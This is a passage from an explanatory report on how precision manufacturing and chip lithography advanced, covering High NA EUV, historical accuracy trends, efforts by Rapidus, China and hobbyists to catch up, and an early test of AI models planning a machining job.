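Printing finer lines at a wavelength of 13.5 nm without lowering *k*₁ requires a larger numerical aperture (NA). ASML calls its machines with an NA of 0.55 "High NA". At that aperture, light on its way to the mask would overlap with light coming back if the optics still reduced the pattern by a factor of four in both directions. The designers therefore reduce it by a factor of eight in one direction. This halves the field, so a large chip needs two exposures that join exactly.

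ASML shipped the first High NA EUV lithography machine to Intel in December 2023. Each machine costs about $380 million, and Tom's Hardware reports that 250 engineers take six months to assemble it on site. ASML announced on 15 July 2026 that Intel was selling laptop processors with some layers printed on High NA machines (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*). Intel also prints the same layers on older EUV machines with matching yields, so this first product does not depend on the new optics.

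*High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten high-NA EUV machines were running at four customers by September 2026. Intel alone had processed more than a million wafers by then, according to ASML (2026). *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the machines were available 84 per cent of the time in July, with a target of 90 per cent for the end of the year. The Belgian research institute imec planned to qualify its machine in the same quarter.

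TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, will wait until 2030. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that older EUV machines can match the 8 nm resolution with two exposures, perhaps at lower cost. TSMC and ASML also want masks twice as long, so that one exposure can again fill the whole field. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033, according to ASML (2026).

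The next step would be a numerical aperture of at least 0.75, called Hyper NA. In October 2026 ASML and Zeiss published a design that could print 5 nm lines and might be ready in about ten years, according to 快科技's *ASML官宣最强光刻机接班人！Hyper NA EUV光刻机蓝图公布* (2026). By the resolution formula, 5 nm requires a *k*₁ of 0.28, close to the limit of 0.25. The design could use the present light source, and Zeiss can already make mirrors that are accurate enough.

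The harder problems are at the wafer. The depth of focus shrinks to about 24 nm, so the photoresist must be thinner. Light polarised in one direction loses contrast at such steep angles, and filtering it out reduces brightness. EUV photons also release electrons that spread through the photoresist and blur the pattern by about 2 nm, however good the mirrors are. New instruments will also be needed. *Mask-side Hyper-NA EUV imaging on the SHARP microscope* describes an EUV microscope that researchers in California have adapted to show how masks would behave in such a machine.

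ASML has not committed to building the machine. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company would go ahead when customers needed it and the business case made sense (quoted in van Gerven (2025), *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*). Two American start-ups are trying other routes. xLight is developing a particle accelerator as a stronger light source, and Substrate is working on X-rays.

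### Waits for ideas, equipment and money

| Delay | Years | What ended it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo repeater to wafer stepper | 1961–1978 | Tobey's proposal, and customers who needed better overlay | Idea and demand |
| First EUV image | About 1983–1985 | Layered mirrors | Equipment |
| Mirrors accurate to 0.3 nm | 1990–2000 | Better ways to test aspheres | Equipment, which itself waited for ideas |
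| Light source of 250 watts | 2005–2017 | Two-pulse method, years of engineering, chipmakers' investment | Equipment and money |
| High-aperture EUV at TSMC | 2026–2030 | Planned for when it pays | Money |

The labels are judgements, and most of the delays had more than one cause. Sommargren's fibre was an idea, but it would have been of little use until someone could polish a mirror well enough to need it. The light source is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI would save time by knowing the answer. An AI could look up the two-pulse method, but the sources also had to run for months without failing, and engineers could find out what broke only by running them.

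Chipmakers' needs also differ from an instrument builder's. Much of the work between AT&T's 50 nm lines in 1990 and the first EUV products in 2019 went into speed, reliability and cost. Someone who wanted a few special chips could accept a far slower machine, or write the pattern with an electron beam, which needs no mask but can take tens of hours per wafer. An AI that wanted millions of advanced processors would still have to solve the problem of speed. Canon sells a machine for $15 to $20 million that instead stamps the pattern into the photoresist. It reaches 14 nm lines, but its overlay error is 2.4 to 3.2 nm, and contact with the wafer causes defects, as it did in contact printing in the 1960s.

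ASML's customers want more lithography machines in 2027 and 2028 than it can build, and some are trying to place orders for 2030, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Zeiss's output of optics limits how many ASML can build. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion at Oberkochen in southern Germany and opened the first new building four years later, in July 2026, according to James (2026), in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*.

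## Long-run data: how fast accuracy has improved and how deep the dependencies go

Each case so far follows one kind of product over a limited period. Three other projects cover a longer period or a wider subject. One charts machining accuracy, one follows a gunmaker through two centuries of factory methods, and one maps which inventions led to which.

### Taniguchi's chart of accuracy

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974. He had studied how machining accuracy had improved, and predicted that the twenty-first century would need accuracies of about a nanometre, according to Jun Taniguchi's *The 50th Anniversary of Nanotechnology*. In 1983 he published a chart that plotted achievable accuracy against the year and extended the trend into the future. The chart divides machining into three classes: normal (ordinary lathes and milling machines), precision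 (such as diamond turning, which cuts soft metals with a diamond tool) and ultraprecision (mainly beams of ions, electrons or light). *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019) compares the chart to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Swyt (1992), in *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology*, used the same three classes to estimate how accurately NIST would have to measure in future. He put the trend at roughly a threefold improvement every ten years. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes

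10 / log₁₀ 3 ≈ 21 years,

and a millionfold improvement, from 0.1 millimetre to 0.1 nanometre, takes about 126 years.

Zhang and colleagues judged that the chart's predictions for 2020 were very close to what manufacturers could already do, especially in the ultraprecision class. In *Manufacturing and Assembly for Vacuum Technology* (2020), Atieh, Favre and Mathot of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, agree about ion beams and X-ray lithography, but their figures for turning and milling accelerator parts are much coarser. The table's figures for 1980 and 2000 come from Swyt, and those for 2020 come from Zhang and colleagues.

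| Class | 1980 | Predicted for 2000 | Predicted for 2020 | Reported in 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.5 µm | 1 µm | 0.2 µm | 10–20 µm (Atieh and colleagues) |
| Precision | 75 nm | 10 nm | 5 nm | About 1 µm (Atieh and colleagues), under 100 nm (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Ultraprecision | 5 nm | Under 1 nm | 0.3 nm | About 0.1 nm, required for EUV mirrors (Zhang and colleagues) |

The prediction held for the finest work but failed for ordinary machining, at least if accuracy means the shape of a whole part. A single dimension is easier to control, and in 1992 Swyt described a production machine designed to hold the bore of a car part to 1.5 µm, which was consistent with the prediction. The best results in diamond turning have hardly improved. The Livermore lathe was already cutting mirrors to 28 nm in the early 1980s, and Atieh and colleagues report that the method's best surface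 finish is the same as in the 1990s.

Some apparent confirmations of the chart may be circular. *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes*, a recent review, gives the current limits of the three classes as 0.8 µm, 8 nm and 0.8 nm, which are almost exactly the chart's predictions for 2000. It seems more likely that these figures come from the chart than that progress stopped for twenty years in all three classes at once.

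### How steady the rate has been

*Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (Swyt, 2001) cites a 1980 analysis that found a tenfold improvement every twenty years. The values Swyt quotes from that analysis support that rate only for the finest work. Ultraprecision tolerances shrank from about 1 µm in 1920–1940 to between 1 and 10 nm in 1980–2000, or tenfold every 20 to 30 years. Normal tolerances went from about 10 µm to just under 1 µm over the same period, little more than one tenfold gain in sixty years. Swyt also reports that a high-accuracy part had a tolerance of 6.25 µm in 1917, slightly better than his 1980 figure for normal machining. The 1917 figure may describe more careful work, but the comparison hardly suggests smooth improvement.

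Measurement accuracy improved in jumps. Before 1917, NBS could calibrate a gauge block to about 0.75 µm. Interferometers reduced this to 0.075 µm in 1922, and further work reduced it to 0.025 µm by 1935. The next threefold gain, to 0.008 µm, took until about 2000.

The same calculation works for gratings and chips, using the earlier cases. If accuracy improves by a factor *F* in *T* years, a tenfold gain takes *T*/log₁₀*F* years on average.

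| Quantity | Start | End | Improvement | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic error of ruling engines | 85 nm, about 1882 | Under 0.5 nm, 1987 | 170 times | 47 |
| Gauge-block calibration | 750 nm, 1917 | 8 nm, 2001 | 94 times | 43 |
| Finest lines on a chip, single exposure | 1 µm, 1978 | 8 nm, 2026 | 125 times | 23 |
| Overlay on a chip | 300 nm, 1978 | 0.7 nm, 2025 | 430 times | 18 |

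The chip industry roughly matched or beat Taniguchi's pace, while gratings and gauge blocks improved at about half that pace. Chipmakers had far more money and a strong reason to spend it, but even their progress has slowed. *Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016) gives an overlay of 2 nm for the EUV machines of 2010. Based on that figure, a tenfold improvement took about 15 years before 2010 and would take about 33 years at the pace since then.

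### Jaikumar's epochs

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied how the Italian gunmaker Beretta controlled its production from about 1500 to the 1980s. Beretta suited the study because its basic product, a metal tube that guides a projectile, changed so little. Jaikumar's colleague Roger Bohn published the study after Jaikumar's death as *From Filing and Fitting to Flexible Manufacturing* (Bohn and Jaikumar 2005).

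Jaikumar divided the period after 1800 into six epochs. In the table, staffing figures are for the smallest workable factory, and rework means correcting defective parts.

| Epoch | Reached Beretta (began elsewhere) | What was new | Productivity gain over the previous epoch | Production workers + support staff | Rework, share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English system | 1810 (1800) | Machine tools, micrometers | 4 times | 40 + 0 | 80% |
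| American system | 1860 (1830) | Special-purpose machines, interchangeable parts | 3 times | 130 + 20 | 50% |
| Taylor system | 1928 (1900) | Engineers time and prescribe each task | 3 times | 240 + 60 | 25% |
| Statistical process control | 1950 (1930) | Charts that show when a process drifts | 1.5 times | 200 + 100 | 8% |
| Numerical control | 1976 (1960) | Programmed machines | 3 times | 50 + 50 | 2% |
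| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 1987 | Computers link the machines and the design work | 3 times | 10 + 20 | 0.5% |

The six gains multiply to 486, which agrees with Jaikumar's statement that output per worker rose about 500-fold. Nearly all of the improvement came while Beretta was adopting a new system. Each of the six adoptions took about ten years, so together they account for roughly 60 of the 177 years between 1810 and 1987.

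Beretta developed none of these systems itself. It adopted the American system by having the American firm Pratt & Whitney build it a complete factory. The ten years are therefore a guide to how long an existing firm needs to absorb methods that already work elsewhere. Beretta spent part of that time reorganising people and changing the nature of their jobs, which an AI running its own factory might avoid. The final staffing figure of 30 leaves out everyone at the firms that built the machines. The study provides little evidence about the limits of accuracy, because gun parts do not need nanometre accuracy.

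### The historical tech tree

The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has been building a map of the history of technology. When he described it in the magazine Asterisk in 2025, it had more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to driverless taxis, and more than 1,700 connections between them. He worked mainly from Wikipedia, and generally included a technology if it had its own page and made something new possible. He dated each technology to its first practical version.

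In principle such a map could show how many steps lie behind an electron microscope or a lithography machine. The depth of any item is

depth = 1 + the greatest depth among the things it needs.

Suppose a flat plate has depth 1. Guideways tested against the plate then have depth 2, a lathe with those guideways 3, a rough screw cut on the lathe 4, a lapped screw 5, a ruling engine 6 and a grating 7. Steel, emery and the diamond are on other branches and add to the depth only if their own chains are longer. But listing three successive lathes instead of one would give the same grating a depth of 9.

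Fortier-Dubois gives no such figure for either machine, and his tree is not suited to producing one. It has only about 1.1 connections per technology, whereas a lithography machine directly needs mirrors, a light source, a stage, photoresist and much else. He acknowledges that many connections are missing and that he had left out the compass and semiconductors for months.

He also counts inspiration as a connection, so a long chain in the tree may contain few real prerequisites. For example, the tree links Colt's revolver to an astronomer's rotating camera of 1874, and that camera to Edison's film camera, although nobody needed a revolver to make a film camera.

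The tree also leaves out most incremental improvements, because a purer steel, a straighter guideway or a screw ten times more regular usually has no Wikipedia page of its own. It therefore probably underrepresents metallurgy and precision machining, where much of the progress consisted of doing the same thing more accurately.

### Generations and their durations

The earlier cases give a more detailed list for three products. Many dates are approximate. "Years of work" is the time from the first serious attempt to a machine or product that met its purpose.

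| Product | Generation | Date | Years since the previous one | Years of work, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screws | Ramsden's second dividing engine | 1774 | – | 14 |
| Screws | Maudslay's lathe with change gears | 1800 | 26 | – |
| Screws | Screws improved after Troughton's test | After 1810 | 10 or more | – |
| Gratings | Rowland's lapped screw and engine | 1880 | Up to 70 | 2 |
| Gratings | Michelson's engine | By 1915 | 35 | Up to 15 |
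| Gratings | Mount Wilson's B engine | 1951 | 36 | 22 |
| Gratings | Ruling under interferometer control | 1955 | 4 | 5 |
| Gratings | Holographic gratings | Late 1960s | More than 10 | Under 10, from the first laser |
| Lithography | Contact printing | 1960 | – | – |
| Lithography | Projection | 1973 | 13 | – |
| Lithography | Wafer stepper | 1978 | 5 | – |
| Lithography | 248 nm light | 1995 | 17 | – |
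| Lithography | 193 nm light | 2002 | 7 | – |
| Lithography | Immersion | 2007 | 5 | – |
| Lithography | EUV | 2019 | 12 | 36 |
| Lithography | High-aperture EUV | 2026 | 7 | – |

The last two columns can differ widely. Rowland needed two years for an advance that came some seventy years after Maudslay's best work. EUV reached factories twelve years after immersion, but engineers had been working on it for 36 years, alongside three other generations of lithography. Adding up the years of work would therefore count some years several times, and adding up the intervals would include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem.

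The number of generations depends even more on how "generation" is defined. Every row below covers the same 48 years, from the wafer stepper in 1978 to high-aperture EUV in 2026.

| What counts as a generation | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Each halving of line width | 7 | 7 years |
| Each new type of machine | 5 | 10 years |
| Each change of light source | 3 | 16 years |
| Each tenfold reduction in line width | 2 | 23 years |

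Multiplying the seven generations from one definition by the 23 years from another gives 161 years for a development that took 48.

The four definitions also do not require that each generation depended on the one before. The sixteen entries in the longer table do not form a single chain, since holographic gratings, for example, did not need a ruling engine. A count of only the dependent generations must therefore be smaller than sixteen. How much smaller cannot be determined from the dates, because they cover only the path people took, and a shorter one may have been possible but never tried.

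### Slow progress and weak demand

A slow stretch in any of these series may mean that greater accuracy was impossible, or that nobody wanted to pay for it. *Precision in Machining* (Soons and Yaniv, 1995) lists the relative costs of surface finishes. A ground and lapped surface with a roughness of 0.1 µm costs about 20 times as much as a roughly turned one of 25 µm, so each tenfold reduction in roughness multiplies the cost by about 3.5. Most manufacturers therefore stop at the accuracy their product needs. This could explain why normal machining fell so far behind Taniguchi's prediction while EUV mirrors kept up with it.

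Greater accuracy can also save money. Soons and Yaniv describe a model aeroplane engine whose piston fitted its cylinder so closely that it needed no piston rings, which made the whole engine cheaper. They add that good data on cost and precision are scarce because firms usually change the design or the process at the same time as the tolerance.

Customers sometimes want speed more than accuracy. In the 1990s, the makers of the Keck telescopes' mirrors finished about one segment a month. Shore calculated that the roughly 800 segments of Europe's Extremely Large Telescope would have taken 66 years at that rate. His group at Cranfield University in England built a machine that grinds a segment to within about a micrometre in 20 hours, ready for polishing. A chart of the best accuracy achieved each year would not show that improvement.

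## Attempts to repeat the development from a lower starting point

Newcomers who repeat earlier work can skip much of the discovery, but they don't all have access to the same tools. Japan's Rapidus could buy the best chip-making machines, while Chinese firms cannot buy EUV machines. Hobbyists have built lathes, printers and simple chips using scrap and second-hand equipment.

### Rapidus: purchased machines and a licensed process

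Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in August 2022 to mass-produce "2-nanometre" chips. heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* points out that such names do not describe real dimensions. The finest lines Rapidus's EUV machine prints are about 13 nm wide. Japanese firms' own logic factories had stopped at the "40-nanometre" generation, so Rapidus was trying to skip about six generations.

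Besides machines, Rapidus acquired knowledge from IBM. In December 2022 the two companies announced that they would develop IBM's 2-nanometre technology together (IBM and Rapidus, 2022). Rapidus agreed to send engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York, and to turn IBM's design into chips a factory could produce, according to IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan*. Most of the later dates in the table come from Asia Electronics Industry's *Rapidus Achieves New Milestone With 2nm Prototype*.

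| Date | Step | Months since founding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Founding | 0 |
| December 2022 | Agreement with IBM | 4 |
| September 2023 | Construction starts in Hokkaido | 13 |
| December 2024 | ASML delivers an EUV machine | 28 |
| April 2025 | First EUV exposure | 32 |
| June 2025 | More than 200 machines connected | 34 |
| July 2025 | First 2-nanometre transistors | 35 |

Rapidus went from an empty site to its first transistors in 22 months. Its president did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025).

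The next step has been much slower. Every advanced processor contains SRAM, a fast memory with several closely matched transistors in each cell. Rapidus needed to produce SRAM reliably by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule. In November it still had no working SRAM, according to insiders cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). They also said dust and stray particles in the clean room had been a persistent problem.

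A working transistor is much weaker evidence of a working process than it may seem. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) explains that tiny variations in manufacture can stop an SRAM cell from storing data reliably, and that a processor may contain hundreds of millions of cells. If each of *N* cells fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them work is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>.

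For half of all chips with 300 million cells to be perfect, *pN* must be about 0.69, so only about two cells in a billion may fail. Designers add spare cells to relax this requirement, but a factory still has to find and remove causes of failure that would never show up in a test of a few hundred transistors.

Rapidus maintains it will start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and its spokesperson pointed to a government-commissioned panel that had found its research was advancing. But in December 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that only standard chips would enter production on that schedule. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the high-performance chips most customers want will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus blames growing customer demands for the delay. TSMC had been making 2-nanometre chips in volume since the summer.

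Rapidus had the equipment, suppliers and a transistor design, so none of these is likely to be the main obstacle. It seems to lack the experience to make more than 200 machines work together cleanly and consistently. Rapidus is an imperfect test of whether such experience can be taught, because IBM no longer runs any chip factories. IBM could pass on what its researchers knew, but nobody there had made this kind of chip in volume.

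### Lithography without access to the best machines

No customer in China has received an EUV machine. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales in 2018, and in 2019 China began recruiting chip experts working abroad. By early 2025 a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light, according to a Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It had not produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

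The team could draw on more than published knowledge because it included former ASML engineers. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Signing bonuses for foreign-based experts started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

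Because the Chinese team already knew which approach worked, it did not have to try several wavelengths, as the Americans had in the 1980s, or wonder whether a tin plasma could be bright enough. It could also give up requirements that matter to a commercial supplier, such as compactness. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that, the team built one many times larger, which fills nearly a whole factory floor.

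Knowledge alone was not enough to obtain the mirrors. According to Reuters, the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun got the light through the optical system well enough for the machine to run, but the optics still need considerable refinement. Tinsley's engineers said in the 1990s that they could make whatever they could test, so the missing equipment probably includes measuring devices as well as polishing machines.

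The light source is another gap. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV source in October 2026 and claimed that 90 per cent of its parts came from China. If the 15 watts were measured at the same point in the machine as the leaders' 10 watts in 2005, Langdao Silex is roughly where they were then, twelve years before ASML reached 250 watts. The company expects to sell the source within three to five years. It will still need long test runs, even though it knows about the two-pulse method.

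Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean experts doubt China can build a commercially useful machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export controls were pointless.

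China has got further with immersion machines, which use 193 nm light. A group led by the firm Shanghai Aishengna began producing them in July 2026, with deliveries planned for that year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The first customers were to include SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a move towards limited commercial use.

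Even here the optics may be foreign. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SMIC is testing a machine that the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng helped develop, and that the Financial Times found the machine's projection lenses came from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably reached China second-hand or by an indirect route. It is unclear whether this machine is the same model as Aishengna's.

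Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, concluded from ASML's history that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for commercial-scale production of immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the first immersion deliveries as an embarrassment for this forecast. The deliveries are some evidence that the forecast was too slow, but a few machines on trial are not yet commercial-scale production.

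ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If "late 2030s" means 2037 to 2039, China would take 12 to 14 years from its 2025 prototype, so its knowledge, hired experts and salvaged parts would together save about a quarter to a third of the time. The government's 2028 target allows three years, but only for producing the first working chips, which is much easier than building machines that run all day in a factory.

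China also took the steps in a different order from the original. Its EUV prototype was running more than a year before it began producing immersion machines. But Chinese chipmakers already had immersion machines from ASML, so this does not prove that EUV can be developed without them.

Russia started further back. In 2025 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre, near Moscow, announced a machine for 350 nm features, developed with the Belarusian firm Planar. Leading factories were working at that level in the mid-1990s. Physicists in Nizhny Novgorod have also proposed EUV machines that use 11.2 nm light from a xenon plasma. Xenon produces less debris than tin, and by the resolution formula the shorter wavelength would make lines about 17 per cent finer. But the builders would need different mirrors, made with ruthenium and beryllium, and could not simply copy masks and photoresists designed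 for 13.5 nm, so they would lose some of the latecomer's advantage of following a known path. The proposal is still only a plan, running into the mid-2030s, so it provides no evidence about how long the work takes.

### Unwritten skill

Rapidus and the Shenzhen project both depended on people who had done similar work before. Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for what such people know but have not written down. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was public, but every laboratory he studied that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who already had a working laser.

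The papers had left out the fact that a certain wire had to be short. Some builders who did not know this made it too long, and their lasers failed. The rule could have been stated in one sentence, but the people who first used a short wire did not realise that its length mattered. An AI that could examine a working laser might notice the short wire, and one that could run enough tests might discover the rule.

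Other skills are harder to put into words, such as a fitter's ability to feel when a scraped surface is nearly flat. Gaps in such skills can last for decades, as they did among British makers of optical glass after Faraday's failure.

The Shenzhen project records some of this knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from lithography machines and put them back together, while a camera over each desk films the work. They earn a bonus for each successful reassembly. The recordings could help later workers, or an AI, learn how the parts fit together and in what order to assemble them. The recordings are less likely to reveal how the parts were made, because a finished mirror does not show which polishing steps produced it.

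It is hard to tell how much of the delay in these projects comes from missing skill, because nobody has repeated the Shenzhen project without the ASML veterans. The project might have taken a few years longer without them or stopped altogether.

### Gingery's lathe

Around 1980 the American machinist David Gingery began publishing a series of seven books on building a metalworking shop from scrap. The first describes a charcoal furnace for melting aluminium, and the second describes a lathe. The builder then uses the lathe to help make a shaper, a milling machine, a drill press and a dividing head, which holds a workpiece at accurately spaced angles. The last book covers a machine for bending sheet metal.

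The builder carves wooden patterns, presses them into damp sand and pours molten scrap into the hollows. The castings are rough, so the builder scrapes the lathe's bed flat and screws steel bars onto it as guideways. The builder then fits the carriage and uses the unfinished lathe to bore its own headstock, which holds the spindle. The hole comes out parallel to the guideways because they controlled the cut. As on Wilkinson's boring mill, the layout of the machine provides accuracy that the casting lacks.

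But much of the lathe's precision comes from parts the builder buys. A steel mill has rolled the guideway bars to a uniform thickness, typically within about 0.05 mm, and a factory has cut the threaded rod that moves the slides. The builder also buys drills, taps and an electric motor. Careful builders report working to one or two thousandths of an inch (25 to 50 µm), a finer tolerance than that of Maudslay's production lathe of about 1800.

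Most builders need several months of evenings and weekends. Gingery's instructions provide nearly all of the design, including the slide rest, and builders already know that a lathe can help to make itself. They still have to cast, scrape and fit by hand, learning each skill as they go. Any hardware shop stocks the parts, so the main obstacles are labour and practice.

An AI with no industry would have to replace those parts too. It could scrape its guideways from rough castings by the three-plate method and make its first screw with Maudslay's inclined knife, but this would add steps that Gingery's readers skip.

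### RepRap and the parts it cannot print

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started the RepRap project in 2005 to design a printer that could make its own parts. The printer builds objects from thin layers of melted plastic. The first model, Darwin, appeared in 2007. One Darwin printed a full set of plastic parts for another, and in May 2008, within minutes of being assembled, the second machine was printing a part for a third.

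Darwin could print about half of its own parts, not counting fasteners. It could not make its motors, electronics, steel rods, bearings or the nozzle that melts the plastic. A person also had to assemble the machine.

Those missing parts provide nearly all the precision. Smooth steel rods make the head travel in a straight line, and the motors determine how far it goes. On a typical later model, a motor makes 200 steps per turn, its electronics divide each step into 16, and each turn moves a belt by 40 mm. The smallest movement is therefore

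40 mm / (200 × 16) = 0.0125 mm.

The printed objects are accurate only to about 0.1 or 0.2 mm because the plastic spreads and shrinks. If the rods were plastic too, each printer would pass its errors on to the next and add some of its own. In practice, the copies are about as good as the original because each gets new steel rods and motors from a factory.

Design was the main obstacle at first, and publishing the RepRap design removed it. Thousands of people built their own printers within a few years, which shows how quickly people can copy a machine when its precise parts are cheap. But publishing the design did not help the printers make those parts, which would take different machines for winding motors, grinding rods and making chips.

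### Homemade chips

Sam Zeloof, a high-school student in New Jersey, made an integrated circuit with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018. The process had 66 steps and took him about twelve hours. In 2021 he finished a second chip, with 100 transistors. Its gates, the parts of the transistors that switch the current, were 10 µm long. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had gates of the same length but 2,300 transistors.

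Zeloof printed his patterns by shining a modified video projector through a microscope. The mirrors on a projector's chip are about 10 µm apart, so a tenfold reduction makes each point of the image about a micrometre wide. He did not need an accurate mask, because the projector's manufacturer had already spaced the mirrors with a modern lithography machine.

He also bought his silicon, and the wafers for the second chip came with two layers already in place, an insulating oxide about 10 nm thick and a layer of conducting silicon on top. This saved him from working with a dangerous gas and meant a professional factory had made the thinnest and most delicate layer of his transistors.

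Student groups called Hacker Fabs, the first at Carnegie Mellon University, publish designs for similar equipment so that others can build it. Each group can start with the previous group's drawings and notes. Their projector-based machines print features of a few micrometres, and the groups have made working transistors.

These builders could use published knowledge instead of repeating most of the research that the industry had done by 1971. Zeloof learned from old textbooks and patents, and reached 10 µm after about five years of part-time work. Equipment is now the main obstacle to going further. An EUV machine prints 13 nm lines, which are about 770 times smaller than 10 µm, and no second-hand projector has the optics to do this.

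### Comparing the attempts

| Attempt | Result | Time | What carried the precision | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | First 2-nanometre transistors, but no working SRAM by November 2026 | 35 months to the transistors | Purchased machines | Unwritten skill |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | EUV light, no working chips as of December 2025 | About 6 years | Salvaged parts and Chinese optics | Equipment and suppliers, mainly for optics |
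| Gingery's lathe | Accuracy of 25–50 µm | Several months, part-time | Rolled steel bars, threaded rod | Labour and practice |
| RepRap | Printed parts accurate to 0.1–0.2 mm | About 3 years to the first copy | Steel rods, motors | Design at first, then equipment for the missing parts |
| Zeloof's second chip | Gates 10 µm long | About 5 years, part-time | Coated wafers, projector, microscope | Equipment |

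The times are not directly comparable because the resources were so different. Rapidus has received about 2.6 trillion yen (roughly $17 billion) from the Japanese government, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), while Zeloof worked in a garage. The funding allowed Rapidus to install 200 machines at once, but it still did not have a working SRAM process by the summer of 2026.

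Secrecy affects both the work and what outsiders know about it. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, so a team may struggle with a problem that another has already solved. Outsiders rely on anonymous insiders for dates, and on announcements from firms that want funding. Rapidus also refuses to discuss its development work, so reports about its SRAM come from unnamed sources.

Sanctions slow Chinese firms by cutting them off from equipment, but they also create customers for Chinese machines. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested local product. Huawei now invests in local suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, a role that a Bernstein analyst quoted by Stanciuc compared to project management. China's slow progress earlier may therefore partly reflect weak demand rather than technical difficulty.

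An AI with full access to today's industry would be in a position like Rapidus's, and an AI without access to the best tools would be in a position like China's. No comparable experiment exists for an AI with no industry at all, because even Gingery's readers used steel that others had rolled, and Zeloof used silicon crystals that others had grown.

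## Trials of AI in machining, instrument design and laboratory work

People did nearly all the designing, planning and fitting in those attempts. Researchers have separately tested AI on several of the steps between an idea and an accurate part. Many of the tests ran only in simulation, and few measured how much time the AI saved.

### Planning how to machine a part

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, 2025) describes an early test by an AI researcher who had also machined prototype rocket-engine parts. Karvonen asked leading models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine, a job most machinists would consider routine. Most of the models could not describe the part correctly, and missed holes and flat faces or invented them. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified most of the features in about one attempt out of four.

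Gemini's plans were still physically unworkable. They often involved clamping one end of the part, machining the other, and then rotating the clamp and part together to drill a cross-hole. The hole's location was inside the clamp, where no drill could have reached it.

Gemini also did not account for how easily the part would bend. The part was more than ten times as long as it was thick, and machinists take special care when that ratio exceeds about three. For a bar held at one end, the bending under a given force rises with the cube of the length, so a bar with a ratio of ten bends about 37 times as much as one of the same thickness with a ratio of three.

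Karvonen's own solution was to start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to size in one deep pass, so that uncut metal supports the part close to the tool. Stiffness rises with the fourth power of thickness, so the uncut bar is 256 (4⁴) times as stiff as the finished part. Machinists usually learn this technique from a mentor, and it contradicts the textbook advice to take several light cuts. Karvonen thought the models failed mainly because so little of this kind of knowledge is written down.

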